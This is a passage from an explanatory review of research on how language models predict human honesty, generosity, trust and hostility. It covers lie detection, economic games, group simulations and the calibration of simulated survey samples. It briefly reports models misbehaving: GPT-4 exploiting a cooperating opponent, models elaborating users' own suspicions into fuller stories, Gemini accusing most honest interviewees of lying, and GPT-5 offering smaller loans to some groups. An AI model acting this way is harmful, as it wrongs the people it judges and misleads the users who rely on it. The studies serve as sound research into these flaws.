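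A third study, with 491 participants and everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit, found the same biases. In the fourth, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was probably the source of the biases. This fits the suspicion that raters' preferences make models too agreeable, but the studies tested the models' decisions and advice, not their predictions of what other people would do.

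The participants' choices were hypothetical too. People probably describe themselves as somewhat more altruistic than they are, so the altruism in the models' answers may exceed that of real behaviour by even more than it exceeded that of the participants' answers.

No study seems to have compared models' forecasts of how many people will take each option in a moral dilemma with what people then did. The closest evidence is GPT-4's forecasts for dictator games, which overestimated people's generosity by about 12 points. But dividing a windfall is a fairly mild moral problem that involves no lie, broken promise or physical harm. Experiments on lost property, cheating and promises would be better tests, as long as their results weren't already in the training data.

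### Why agreement about right and wrong says little about conduct

Almost everybody would agree that someone who has accepted a lost wallet should try to contact its owner, but in the worldwide experiment described earlier, recipients reported only 40% of the wallets without money. A model could reproduce that judgment perfectly and still predict a reporting rate of 10% or 90%. To predict the real rate, it would also have to estimate how much bother people will put up with and how often they mean to do something and then forget.

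In Li and Ji's climate experiment, participants rated how strongly they believed in climate change and could do up to eight rounds of a tedious task to have trees planted. Many participants' effort didn't match their belief, and the correlation between the two was only 0.11. The correlation was stronger among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, at 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from the person's values and beliefs to their behaviour.

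The model expected people to act in line with their stated beliefs. That expectation can be generous or cynical, depending on the person. Suppose a model has the right average and spread for both belief and effort. If someone's belief is one standard deviation above average, the best linear prediction of their effort is r standard deviations above average, where r is the correlation between belief and effort.

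| Person's belief | Expected effort in people | Expected effort in the model | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | +0.11 | +0.39 | +0.28 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One standard deviation below average | −0.11 | −0.39 | −0.28 |

The model overestimates how well people with admirable opinions behave and underestimates how well others behave, but its average error is zero. In a moral dilemma where nearly everyone agrees on what is right, the same bias would make it overestimate how many people do the right thing. Where many people say they see nothing wrong with cheating, it would overestimate how many of them cheat.

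When Li and Ji rewrote a message about the scientific consensus to argue against climate action, GPT-4o-mini's predicted effect on belief fell by about 4.5 points, as it should have. But its predictions for effort changed in no consistent direction across the three messages they rewrote.

Li and Ji told the model that behaviour usually changes less, and more slowly, than attitudes do, but this didn't reliably improve its predictions either. For the message about scientific consensus, it reduced the error in the predicted effect on effort by about 2 points. For the message that had people imagine their future selves, it increased the error by 8 points, because the model had already been underestimating that message's effect.

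## Whether models see lies and hostility where people do not

The economic games measure selfishness, but an observer can also be cynical by mistaking honest people for liars or accidents for attacks. The most direct evidence of cynicism in a language model comes from lie detection. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash assessed people whom interviewers had questioned about cheating, and judged more than three quarters of them to be lying. But some other models judge almost everything they read to be honest, and the same Gemini model judged too many people honest when they talked about their friends.

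### Models that believe almost everything

In a typical lie detection experiment, people judge statements, half of which are true and half lies. They usually call too many of them true, which is known as truth bias. Calling too many of them lies is lie bias. The signed error is the share judged true minus the share that is true, so it is positive for truth bias and negative for lie bias.

*Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a review of more than 200 studies in which people judged about 57% of statements true, which is about 7 points too high if half were true. They recognised 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies. Overall they were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

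This truth bias may be a sensible habit that misleads people in the laboratory. According to Levine's truth-default theory, most people are honest most of the time, so believing them is usually correct. Someone with the same habit will look gullible in a laboratory where half of the statements are lies.

Early chatbots were more likely than people to judge a message true. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and models under several prompts. People judged 59 to 64% of messages true, while the models judged 67 to 99% true. If half the messages were true, people overestimated the share of true messages by 9 to 14 percentage points, and models by 17 to 49.

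The wording of the prompt explains most of the variation in how often the models judged messages true. With a neutral question, the three models together judged 99% of messages true and caught 1% of the lies. When the prompt raised the possibility of deception, they still judged 97% true. When told that half of the messages were lies, they judged 67% true and caught 45% of the lies. The models could doubt people, but they rarely did until they were told how common lying was.

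### Newer models and a change of wording

In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) repeated the test with eight models, three similar prompts and 200 hotel reviews, half honest and half fake. The table gives the share of reviews that six of the models judged honest. An asterisk marks models that reason step by step before they answer.

| Model | Neutral question | Told the text might be deceptive | Told that half are deceptive |
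|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 93% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1* | 92.5% | 69% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet* | 66.5% | 29% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 53.5% | 52.5% |
| o3* | 57.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% |

The reasoning models judged 59% of reviews honest on average, and the other models judged 71% honest. Barkett and colleagues write that even the reasoning models have more truth bias than people, but 59% is at the bottom of the human range that Markowitz and Hancock found. The reasoning models ranged widely, from 45% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

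Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model in the table with a clear lie bias. It had a truth bias with the neutral question, but its signed error was −21 points with the second prompt, which only added a sentence saying that the text might be deceptive. The published figures imply that, with the second prompt, it judged just under 40% of the honest reviews and about 20% of the fake ones to be honest. Its accuracy also fell, from 69.5% to 59.5%.

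GPT-4.1 correctly identified 98% of honest reviews but only 16% of fake ones. Barkett and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. That seems doubtful, because the prompts expressed no opinion for the model to agree with. A bias towards answering "honest" would produce the same numbers.

Hotel reviews are also a narrow test of what models expect of people. Fake reviews are a familiar problem, so a model could be quick to judge reviews fake without expecting the people it talks to to be dishonest. The reviews had been public since 2011, so the models may have seen them in training, although that should have made their judgments more accurate, not more biased towards calling reviews fake.

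### Cheats and friends

Markowitz and Levine ran 12 studies in which Gemini watched or listened to real people and judged whether they were lying. In some studies, the speakers described their feelings about friends. In others, an interviewer asked them whether they had cheated in a game. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports more than 19,000 AI judges, but they were all the same model, sometimes told to imitate different people.

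Gemini labeled 71.7% of the speakers truthful when they talked about friends, and 57.7% of its labels were correct. If half of these speakers were lying, it labeled about 79% of the honest ones and 64% of the liars truthful. That difference of about 15 points is larger than is usual for human judges.

In one of the cheating studies, Gemini correctly identified 85.8% of the liars, but it also accused 80.5% of the honest people of lying. It was only about 5 percentage points more likely to accuse a liar than an honest person.

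This is a large cynical error. If half of the people in that study were lying, Gemini classified about 17% of all of them as truthful when 50% were, a signed error of −33 points. No current model's forecast of generosity or cooperation has been nearly as far below the human figure.

### How the share of liars changes accuracy

A judge's accuracy depends on how many people are lying as well as on the judge's skill. If a share $b$ of people are lying, and the judge recognises a share $L$ of the liars and a share $T$ of the honest people, then

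$$\text{accuracy} = bL + (1-b)T$$

The table applies this to Gemini's results in the cheating study ($L = 85.8\%$, $T = 19.5\%$) and to the averages for people in the large review ($L = 47\%$, $T = 61\%$). The assumption is that each judge's $L$ and $T$ stay the same when the share of liars changes. The last column shows how accurate someone would be if they believed everybody.

| Share who are lying | Gemini | Typical people | Believing everybody |
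|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 48% | 10% |
| 50% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| 10% | 26% | 60% | 90% |

Gemini appears about as good as people at detecting lies in a laboratory where half of the speakers lie, but about three in four of its judgments are wrong when only one person in ten lies. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) describes the opposite pattern in people, who are right about honest messages and fooled by lies as long as they believe by default.

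Accuracy also understates the harm to honest people. Suppose a company uses Gemini to question 1,000 employees about a theft, and 100 of them lie. The model would classify about 86 of the liars and about 725 of the 900 honest employees as lying. Only about 11% of the people it classified as lying would be liars, compared with 10% of people picked at random.

Markowitz and Levine also tested Gemini on a realistic mixture of interviews, in which lies were rare. Its accuracy was 15.9%, while people are right about these interviews more than 70% of the time. The worked example used different interviews, so it doesn't apply directly, but Gemini must have disbelieved most of the honest people to score so low. Cohen, in *Can AI detect when a person is lying*, gives an accuracy of 42.7% for the longer interviews, which averaged a little over two minutes.

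That 70% is unusually high for people and is probably largely due to the interviewers' questions. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people are normally no better than chance at detecting lies, and that police officers do not do significantly better. With strategic questioning or a structured method of analysing what someone said, people can reach about 70%. Gemini seems to have made little use of whatever the questions revealed.

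### Why an interrogation may invite suspicion

Gemini can't have a fixed tendency to judge that people are lying, since it judged most people who talked about their friends to be truthful. Something about the cheating interviews made it more likely to judge that people were lying, and the interrogation itself is an obvious possible cause.

People react to such signals too. *The Brunswik Lens Model* describes truth-default theory, which holds that people believe others until something makes them suspicious, such as a sign of deception. An interview about cheating could itself trigger suspicion, because outside the laboratory interviewers usually question people they already have reason to suspect. In an experiment, they also question honest players.

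Training text could strengthen the association. In detective novels and news reports, people who deny a crime often turn out to be guilty, and innocent people who were questioned make less interesting stories. A model that has learned how such scenes usually continue may call a denial a lie without expecting strangers to lie in general. This would be a form of the reporting bias that makes murder seem more common in text than it is, but limited to one kind of scene. Nobody has tested this explanation.

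Denials are also hard to judge because people who haven't cheated will answer "no", and so will most people who have. A judge who can't tell them apart has to guess how many of the people being questioned are guilty, and Gemini evidently assumed a very high share. The study's preprint, *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, describes a "strong guilt bias in transgression denials".

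The two sets of recordings differ in too many ways to settle the matter. Talking about a friend differs from denying an offence in subject, tone and the presence of an accuser. A better comparison would show Gemini the same denials twice, telling it in one introduction that the interviewers questioned only suspects and in the other that they questioned everybody. If its judgements changed a lot, the lie bias would come mainly from what the model infers about the setting.

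Telling the model to play a role did not make its judgments more accurate. Markowitz and Levine had it judge as a federal investigator and as a first-year student, among other roles. Cohen writes that these roles changed how trusting the model was without improving its accuracy, while *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), which reviews this research, reports no meaningful change in trust or accuracy.

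No one appears to have repeated the cheating study with a newer model. It used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was small and cheap even for its time and has since been replaced by several generations of models. The closest thing to a replication is the finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was biased toward judging hotel reviews as lies with two of three prompts. This shows that Gemini is not the only model that can be too suspicious, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also old by now.

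### An accident or an attack

When a navy ship sinks near a rival country, a government has to decide whether the rival attacked it or something went wrong on board. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), Zhu, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a problem of this kind from a 2022 experiment by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues. Only some versions of the scenario mentioned deaths. Mentioning them made people more likely to suspect hostile intent, even though deaths don't show whether an incident was deliberate.

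The human data came from 771 groups and 760 people who decided alone. Some groups discussed the incident as equals, while others advised a leader who made the decision. Zhu and colleagues simulated each member of these groups, gave each simulated participant a background from the original survey, and had them discuss the incident in a chatroom.

| Setting | Did deaths make people see more hostility? | Did deaths make GPT-4o see more hostility? |
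|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | Yes | Yes |
| Group with a leader | Yes | Yes |
| Group of equals | Yes | No clear effect |

The transcripts suggest that the groups of equals differed because the simulated advisers took the scenario's words "without further information" as an instruction not to jump to conclusions. In one group that had read about deaths, the advisers discussed mechanical failure, proposed gathering intelligence with allies, and mostly concluded that hostile intent was unlikely or somewhat unlikely, though one refused to give a probability.

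A model that generally expected hostility would be unlikely to respond like this. But the transcripts are selected examples, and Zhu and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because it had shown restraint on an earlier foreign policy benchmark. They also ran the original task, without invented backgrounds, on 14 other leading models, but only to check the direction of the effects.

The main results are differences between scenarios with and without deaths. Like forecasts of how messages change people's answers, these differences can't show whether GPT-4o saw more hostility than people did overall. Zhu and colleagues also compared the full spread of answers given alone. Adding backgrounds to the prompt increased the distance between the model's answers and people's from 0.078 to 0.178, but that distance doesn't show whether the model's answers became more hostile or more charitable.

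Another of their tasks tested whether a proposal loses support when it comes from an adversary. People who decided alone showed no clear effect, and neither did GPT-4o when the prompt gave it a background to imitate. GPT-4o did show the effect without a background, so how wary of an adversary it appears can depend on the identity the prompt assigns it.

### Cold supervisors and unpaid debts

For *What Did They Mean?* (2026), Yuan, Han and colleagues wrote 24 short prompts about puzzling behaviour in romances, friendships, schools and workplaces. In one, a supervisor has been cold in two meetings for no stated reason. They gave each prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025 and collected 72 answers.

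Only nine of the answers (12.5%) admitted that the situation was unclear, avoided settling on one interpretation, and gave no advice that depended on one. The most common failure was giving advice that depended on one interpretation, which all the other 63 answers did. Many of these 63 used words such as "maybe" but still favoured a single explanation.

Yuan and colleagues did not score whether the interpretations were charitable or hostile. The examples they print tend to be charitable. Gemini wrote that a woman who had laughed all evening was probably interested in another date, and Claude told a student who felt undervalued by a teacher that they were "probably reading too much into it". Gemini also recommended a gentle conversation with a friend who hadn't repaid a debt. But these examples illustrate other points, and there are too few to establish a general tendency.

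Whether a model leans toward a hostile or a kind interpretation may depend on what the user already suspects or hopes. In 20 of the 72 answers, the models expanded the user's own suspicion or hope into a fuller story. This was more common when the prompt was in the first person (36% of answers) than in the third (19%). Someone who asks whether a colleague is trying to undermine them might therefore get a hostile interpretation, while someone who hopes the colleague is just busy might get a kind one. Such a model could make a suspicious person more suspicious without having a general bias toward hostile interpretations.

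The 12.5% figure is also less reliable because one person did the coding, and the paper reports no check on whether a second person would have agreed. The study also had no human comparison. Friends who hear about a cold supervisor also tend to offer a theory and some advice, and they might leave the reason for the coldness open no more often than the models did.

In Wu and Shi's whistleblower study, ten models attributed less malice than human readers did. Researchers have also studied whether models explain behaviour by a person's character or by the situation. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) finds biases in how three open models, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, do this. Such a bias isn't necessarily hostile, because someone who attributes every act to character will give a donor too much credit as well as a latecomer too much blame.

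### Deciding whom to trust

Surveys ask whether most people can be trusted, but in practice people decide whether to trust a particular person. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared how five models and about 1,000 people make such decisions. They read about a manager, a friend who wanted a loan, a friend who was starting a charity, a trip guide or a babysitter. Each description made the person seem high or low in competence, kindness and integrity, and gave an age, sex and religion. They then made a decision, such as how much to lend, and rated the person's character from 1 to 5. The models did this a total of 43,200 times.

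The models reacted much more strongly than people to the descriptions. These are the average ratings of the manager's integrity.

| Rater | Described as low in integrity | Described as high in integrity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.14 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 4.30 |
| o3-mini | 1.61 | 4.72 |
| GPT-5 | 1.40 | 4.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.18 | 4.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.02 | 4.82 |

All five models rated dishonest managers lower than people did and honest managers higher, so a study that described only one kind would have made the models look either cynical or naive. Averaged over both descriptions, every model rated the manager slightly higher than people did, by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

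The same tendency is clearer in the other four scenarios. In all 25 comparisons across the five scenarios, the models rated the integrity of the person described as honest higher than people did. They rated the person described as dishonest lower than people did in only 14 of the 25.

Part of the difference arises because people tended to see a manager as good or bad overall, so they gave lower honesty ratings to managers who seemed honest but unkind. People's ratings of kindness and integrity had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.13 to 0.57 for the models. Each "honest" average includes managers who seemed unkind or incompetent, so this tendency pulls people's averages towards the middle.

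Every description also contained evidence about the person's character, so the ratings show how models respond to evidence more than what they expected before seeing it. None described a person about whom the reader knows nothing good or bad, which is the case that matters most for a cynical prior.

How a model responds to the age, sex and religion in each description comes closer to showing what it expects of a stranger. With the character ratings held constant, GPT-5 recommended lending about $5,400 more to a man than to a woman, $23,000 more to a 60-year-old than to a 20-year-old, and $6,200 less to a Muslim than to a Christian. None of these differences was statistically significant among people, though only about 200 people took part in the loan scenario. A smaller loan doesn't necessarily mean the model expected dishonesty, because a loan also depends on how likely the business seems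 to succeed. Still, a model could be accurate about people on average but too suspicious of particular groups.

### A proper test of hostile attribution

Hostile attribution bias is the tendency to see hostility in unclear behaviour, and psychologists have measured it in people for decades. In one test, the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire, people read short scenes and explain why someone acted as they did. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) uses language models to score people's answers. To test the models themselves, researchers could have them answer such questions. Human raters should score the answers, because a model with this bias might fail to detect it in another model.

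Each scene should have three versions that differ only in the evidence of intent. For example, a colleague walks past without saying hello. In the accidental version, the colleague is reading a message and doesn't look up. In the hostile version, the colleague looks up, makes eye contact and turns away. The ambiguous version leaves out these details. Researchers would ask people and models to estimate in how many of 100 such cases the colleague meant to be rude.

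In the invented results below, the signed error is people's estimate minus the model's, so a negative number is again cynical.

| | Accidental version | Ambiguous version | Hostile version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's estimate | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| First model's estimate | 30 | 60 | 95 |
| Signed error | −20 | −20 | −5 |
| Second model's estimate | 2 | 40 | 99 |
| Signed error | +8 | 0 | −9 |

The first model overestimates hostility, especially where there is little or no evidence of it. The second exaggerates evidence both for and against hostility, as Lerman and Dover's models did, but isn't biased toward hostility when evidence is missing. In a test that used only the hostile version, the second model would appear more cynical than the first.

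The human estimates should come from a broad sample, since people differ in how readily they see hostility. Because people may be wrong themselves, their estimates would show only whether a model is more suspicious than they are, not whether it is wrong. Some of the scenes should therefore come from real incidents in which the intention later became clear, where researchers could check both people's and models' estimates against the actual intention.

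The wording should vary as much as the scenes. Each scene should have three versions, one with a neutral question, one with a warning that the person may have meant harm, and one with a hint that they probably didn't, because one sentence turned Claude 3.7 Sonnet's truth bias into a lie bias. Some scenes should be in the first person and some in the third. Yuan and colleagues have published their prompts and all 72 answers, so a few human raters could start by scoring the answers as charitable or hostile.

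## What wrong expectations do to simulations and negotiations

A wrong expectation does harm when somebody relies on it. A government might test an announcement on simulated people who are calmer than real ones, or a model bargaining for a customer might reject a deal because it wrongly predicts that the seller would break it.

### Group chats with little disagreement

In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek write 4,400 group chats, with a single model writing every participant's messages in each chat. Most groups had two to eight members, each with a described background, who took turns writing two or three sentences on topics such as government surveillance.

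The researchers compared these chats with conversations between pairs of paid crowd workers, who either played invented characters or discussed articles they had just read. A program that scores the tone of words rated the models' messages as clearly more positive than people's. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came closest to people, with no significant difference from one of the two sets of human conversations. The models also used fewer words of disagreement and negation, repeated one another more, and mostly stuck to the first subject that came up. Bian and colleagues ran one small model in groups of up to 32, and its chats became more cheerful as groups grew beyond five members.

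Part of the difference in tone may come from message length. The program adds up the scores of individual words, so longer messages tend to get more extreme scores, and the models probably wrote longer messages than the crowd workers did. But two strangers paid to chat have little reason to quarrel, so people in a real political argument would probably differ from the models even more.

When Bian and colleagues had the models make up participants, most models also produced a far larger share of professionals, such as teachers and engineers, than the world has, and hardly any farm workers or labourers.

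| Occupation | World employment, 2023 | Participants the models invented | Mentions of occupations in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6 to 62.2% | 52.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | up to 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Farm workers, labourers and similar | 40.2% | 0.7 to 6.4% | 1.7% |

World employment is a harsh standard, because a model writing in English about a suburb is presumably describing a rich country, where few people work on farms. Even so, the models' choices are closer to the books than to world employment. The same reporting bias that makes murder seem common in text makes society look more prosperous here than it is.

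Bian and colleagues link the cheerful tone to preference training, though they describe the link as a correlation. In two collections of rated answers that developers use for this training, the answers with high ratings were more positive than those with low ratings. This could happen even if raters don't prefer flattery, since refusals and apologies contain negative words and also disappoint users. Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because the two reasoning models also went through it and were less positive than the other six.

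### What a policy test would miss

Bian and colleagues warn that agents like these would make a panic look unlikely. They did not simulate a panic, but an invented example shows how the mistake could arise. Suppose a supermarket chain can supply 120% of what it normally sells, each customer who panics buys five times the usual amount, and the government is choosing between two announcements about a possible shortage.

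| Announcement | Real customers who panic | Real demand | Simulated customers who panic | Simulated demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 10% | 140% | 2% | 108% |
| Reassuring | 4% | 116% | 1% | 104% |

The alarming announcement empties the shelves, but in the simulation neither announcement does. The model is wrong about only 8% of customers for the alarming announcement and 3% for the other, and it correctly picks the better one. Its errors still matter because the outcome depends on a small minority of customers. In reality, empty shelves would also frighten more customers into hoarding.

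Agreeable agents could make a simulation of misinformation underestimate or overestimate how far rumours spread. They may be less likely than people to start a malicious rumour, but if they rarely contradict each other, a rumour that somebody else plants could spread further than it would among people. The first topic raised tends to dominate these chats, so the result may also depend heavily on what the first speaker happens to write. A researcher who ran the simulation only once for each policy could mistake the effect of that first message for an effect of the policy.

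Simulations can also produce effects that experiments with people did not find. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Cui and colleagues used language models to replicate 156 experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

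Simulated people can be polite and still be less generous than the people they represent. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, compared 1,052 American adults with simulations of the same people, and have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. Given only basic facts about each person, such as age, race and party, the model produced simulated people who put 56% of their money into a public goods game, while the real people put in 74%. If a voluntary flood fund needed 65% to succeed, a test on these simulated people would wrongly predict failure, and a town might impose a levy it didn't need.

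### What distrust costs, and what trust costs

In a negotiation, the model with the wrong expectation also acts on it. Suppose a model and a person each choose whether to cooperate, and the model earns the following points.

| | Person cooperates | Person defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| Model defects | 8 | 5 |

This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator. If the person cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating pays when

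$$10p > 8p + 5(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 71\%$$

If people cooperate 80% of the time, a model should cooperate and earn 8 points on average. A model that expects only 60% will defect, because it calculates that cooperating earns 6 points and defecting earns 6.8. It then earns 7.4 on average, which may look like a success because it is more than the model expected, but cooperating would have earned 0.6 points more.

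The model loses more in later rounds, because a person who cooperated and got nothing has a good reason to defect next. Once both defect, each earns 5 points. Over ten rounds, the model would earn about 52 points if the person defected from the second round on, compared with 80 if it always cooperated and people kept cooperating 80% of the time.

The person's early cooperation could correct the model's expectation, but probably not fast enough. Suppose the model treats its 60% estimate as if it came from ten past encounters, six of them cooperative. It would have to see five cooperative moves in a row before its estimate passed 5/7, and few people would cooperate that long with someone who kept defecting. When the person gives up and defects, the model's low expectation seems to have been right.

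Too much trust also loses points. If people cooperate 60% of the time and the model expects 80%, it cooperates and earns 6 points when it could have earned 6.8 by defecting. Trusting someone who always defects loses 5 points a round, while distrusting someone who always cooperates loses only 2. But an over-trusting player quickly discovers its mistake because it keeps earning nothing, while a distrustful player may never discover it. In the trust game, for example, someone who sends no money never learns how much would have come back.

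A large signed error can also be harmless. If 95% of people cooperate and the model expects 72%, it is off by 23 points but still makes the right choice. In a single round, an error does harm only if the real and expected rates fall on opposite sides of the threshold where the best choice changes.

### Models that play against people

Real experiments are harder to interpret because a model may defect for reasons unrelated to what it expects. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earned 8 points if they both cooperated and 5 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 10 and the other earned 0. Defecting always earns more points in a single round, so the only expectations that matter are about what the other player will do in later rounds.

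When GPT-4 played against a program that defected once and then always cooperated, it never cooperated again after the defection. A cynical expectation doesn't seem to explain this, because GPT-4 defected in every round even when Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the program would defect only once. Exploiting the program's cooperation in this way earned GPT-4 the most points. GPT-4 did start to cooperate again when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

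In a coordination game, Akata and colleagues found a clearer gap between what a model expects and what it does. Both players earned points only if they picked the same option, but each preferred a different one. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played a program that alternated, it correctly predicted the pattern from the fifth round on but kept choosing the option it preferred. It began to take turns when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

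Then 195 people played both games against GPT-4. One condition used the ordinary model, and the other used the version that predicted first. People coordinated more often with the predicting version and earned more in the coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores didn't clearly change. People were also more likely to think the predicting version was human. These gains came from making the model use its expectation, and the study doesn't show that the expectation became more accurate.

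Base models' better predictions of repeated play would also help only if the model used them to choose good moves. Poor choices can reduce a model's payoff, as they did for the models that offered human responders far too little or far too much in the ultimatum game.

### How people treat a model

People don't treat a model exactly as they treat each other. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 young adults played 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against each of three opponents. The researchers described one as a human, one as a program following fixed rules and one as a language model, but all three were GPT-4 Turbo. Participants cooperated 54% of the time with the supposed human and 48% with each of the supposed machines. The study is small and GPT-4 Turbo is old, but the opponent's real identity can't explain the difference.

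Nearly all the human figures for these games come from people who played other people, so a model that forecasts them perfectly may still expect too much cooperation when the other players know it is a model. In the invented game above, if 75% of people cooperate with each other but only 69% cooperate with a model, the model should cooperate when people think it is human and defect when they know it isn't. In the second case, 69% is the accurate forecast, even though it looks 6 points too cynical against the usual benchmark.

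People may also expect models to be cleverer than they are. Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play the game of guessing two-thirds of the average in groups of three. The students chose 29 on average against two people and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose zero, the Nash equilibrium, rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to it, while four expected them to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize.

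Both models, which were early versions, chose 50. The students' mistake didn't hurt their result, because any number below 50 would have beaten two opponents who both chose 50. A wrong expectation could do harm in a bargain, where someone who expects a model to be cooperative may ask for too much, and someone who expects it to calculate may accept a poor offer as the best available.

People also judge a model's choices differently from a person's. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to rate how appropriate various choices were, with a bonus for matching the most common rating. British participants considered an equal split of £10 the most appropriate, whether a person divided the money or had a model do it. But they rated eight of the 11 possible splits, including the equal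 one, as less appropriate when the model made the decision.

American participants rated it more appropriate to reject a model's offer in the ultimatum game than a person's, but the difference was clear only for offers of more than half the money. They were judging appropriateness and had no offer of their own to accept, so the ratings don't show that people would turn down £7 out of £10. The ratings do suggest that generous offers won't reliably earn a model goodwill. Niszczota and Antoniou also cite an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which people held out for higher offers when a language model was the proposer.

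### Telling the model more about each person

Park and colleagues tested the most obvious way to improve simulations, which is to give the model better information about each person. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of the 1,052 participants about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers then put a participant's interview and survey answers into the prompt and had Claude Opus 5.5 answer other questions as that person.

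On questions from the General Social Survey, accuracy rose from 60.4% with only basic facts to 72.8% with the interview and surveys. Participants who answered again two weeks later gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. The added information helped predict average answers as well as differences between people. The average error in a question's mean answer fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations. Much of the benefit may be available with less data, since interviews alone gave an accuracy of 69.4%, and randomly removing 80% of each transcript lowered this only to 67.1%.

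Park and colleagues also combined the three standard questions about trust in people into a scale from −1 to 1. Real participants averaged −0.16. Simulations given basic facts were slightly too trusting, averaging −0.02, and adding the interview and surveys moved the average only a little closer, to −0.05. Simulations given the interview alone were too distrustful, averaging −0.24.

The same simulated people were less trusting when they had to send money. The table shows signed errors in brackets, in percentage points. The last column shows Qwen3.5-27B, an open model the researchers trained further on other participants' answers.

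| Game | Real people | Basic facts only | Interview and surveys | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, share sent | 68% | 54% (−14) | 52% (−16) | 90% (+22) |
| Public goods game, share contributed | 74% | 56% (−18) | 56% (−18) | 90% (+16) |
| Prisoner's dilemma, share who cooperated | 64% | 98% (+34) | 70% (+6) | |

The interview and surveys removed most of the error in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust and public goods games, they helped the model tell people apart, but the signed errors stayed the same or grew slightly. The correlation between real and simulated choices rose from 0.05 to 0.14 in the trust game and from 0.06 to 0.14 in the public goods game. These correlations are still low compared with those between people's own choices two weeks apart, which were 0.50 and 0.46.

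The negative errors may not reflect a low opinion of people. When the prompt contained no information about the person, Claude Opus 5.5 sent half the money, contributed half, and always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. It seems to have chosen the middle option when there was one and the kind option otherwise. The participants were also more generous than players in most earlier experiments, and the simulated people would look slightly too generous compared with the usual averages.

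### Training on human choices

Park and colleagues got the most accurate survey answers by further training a Qwen model on other participants' answers to the same questions. With the interviews and surveys in its prompt, the trained model reached 75.2%, compared with 69.0% without this training. The error in mean answers fell to 0.11 standard deviations. A standard statistical program trained on such answers, with no language model, reached 72.6%. Because the training covered the same questions, these results don't show how well the model would do on new questions.

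In the trust and public goods games, the model underestimated people's generosity before the training and overestimated it afterward. Its average error for individual choices fell, but this was because it predicted the same choice for nearly everyone. As with survey answers, having the model estimate the probability of each choice might avoid this.

Other researchers trained a model called Centaur on choices from many psychology experiments. Centaur is stronger evidence that such training can help with unfamiliar tasks, but its scores don't show whether its predictions became less cynical or less generous.

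### Correcting the average with a small human sample

Hullman and colleagues argue that neither better prompts nor further training can guarantee unbiased results, because a model that matches people on one task may fail on the next. They recommend statistical calibration when researchers want to confirm a finding. Researchers put the question to a modest number of real people, have the model predict those same people's answers, and use the difference to correct a larger simulated sample. In its simplest form, the corrected average is

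$$\text{corrected average} = \bar{f} - \bar{e}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average answer in the large simulated sample and $\bar{e}$ is the mean signed error among the real people. Suppose that 5,000 simulated people contribute 56% of their money on average. A further 200 real people contribute 74%, and the model had predicted 57% for them. The signed error is −17 points, so the corrected average is 73%.

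This is the only remedy here that targets the signed error directly. It works whether the model's forecasts are too cynical or too generous, but the real people have to be a fair sample of the simulated population. It also corrects forecasts only for the question those people answered. A correction from a public goods game would make the prisoner's dilemma forecasts in the table worse, because the errors there have the opposite sign.

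Correlation determines whether the simulated people add anything. With a very large simulated sample and the best weighting of its answers, $n$ real people give an average as precise as

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

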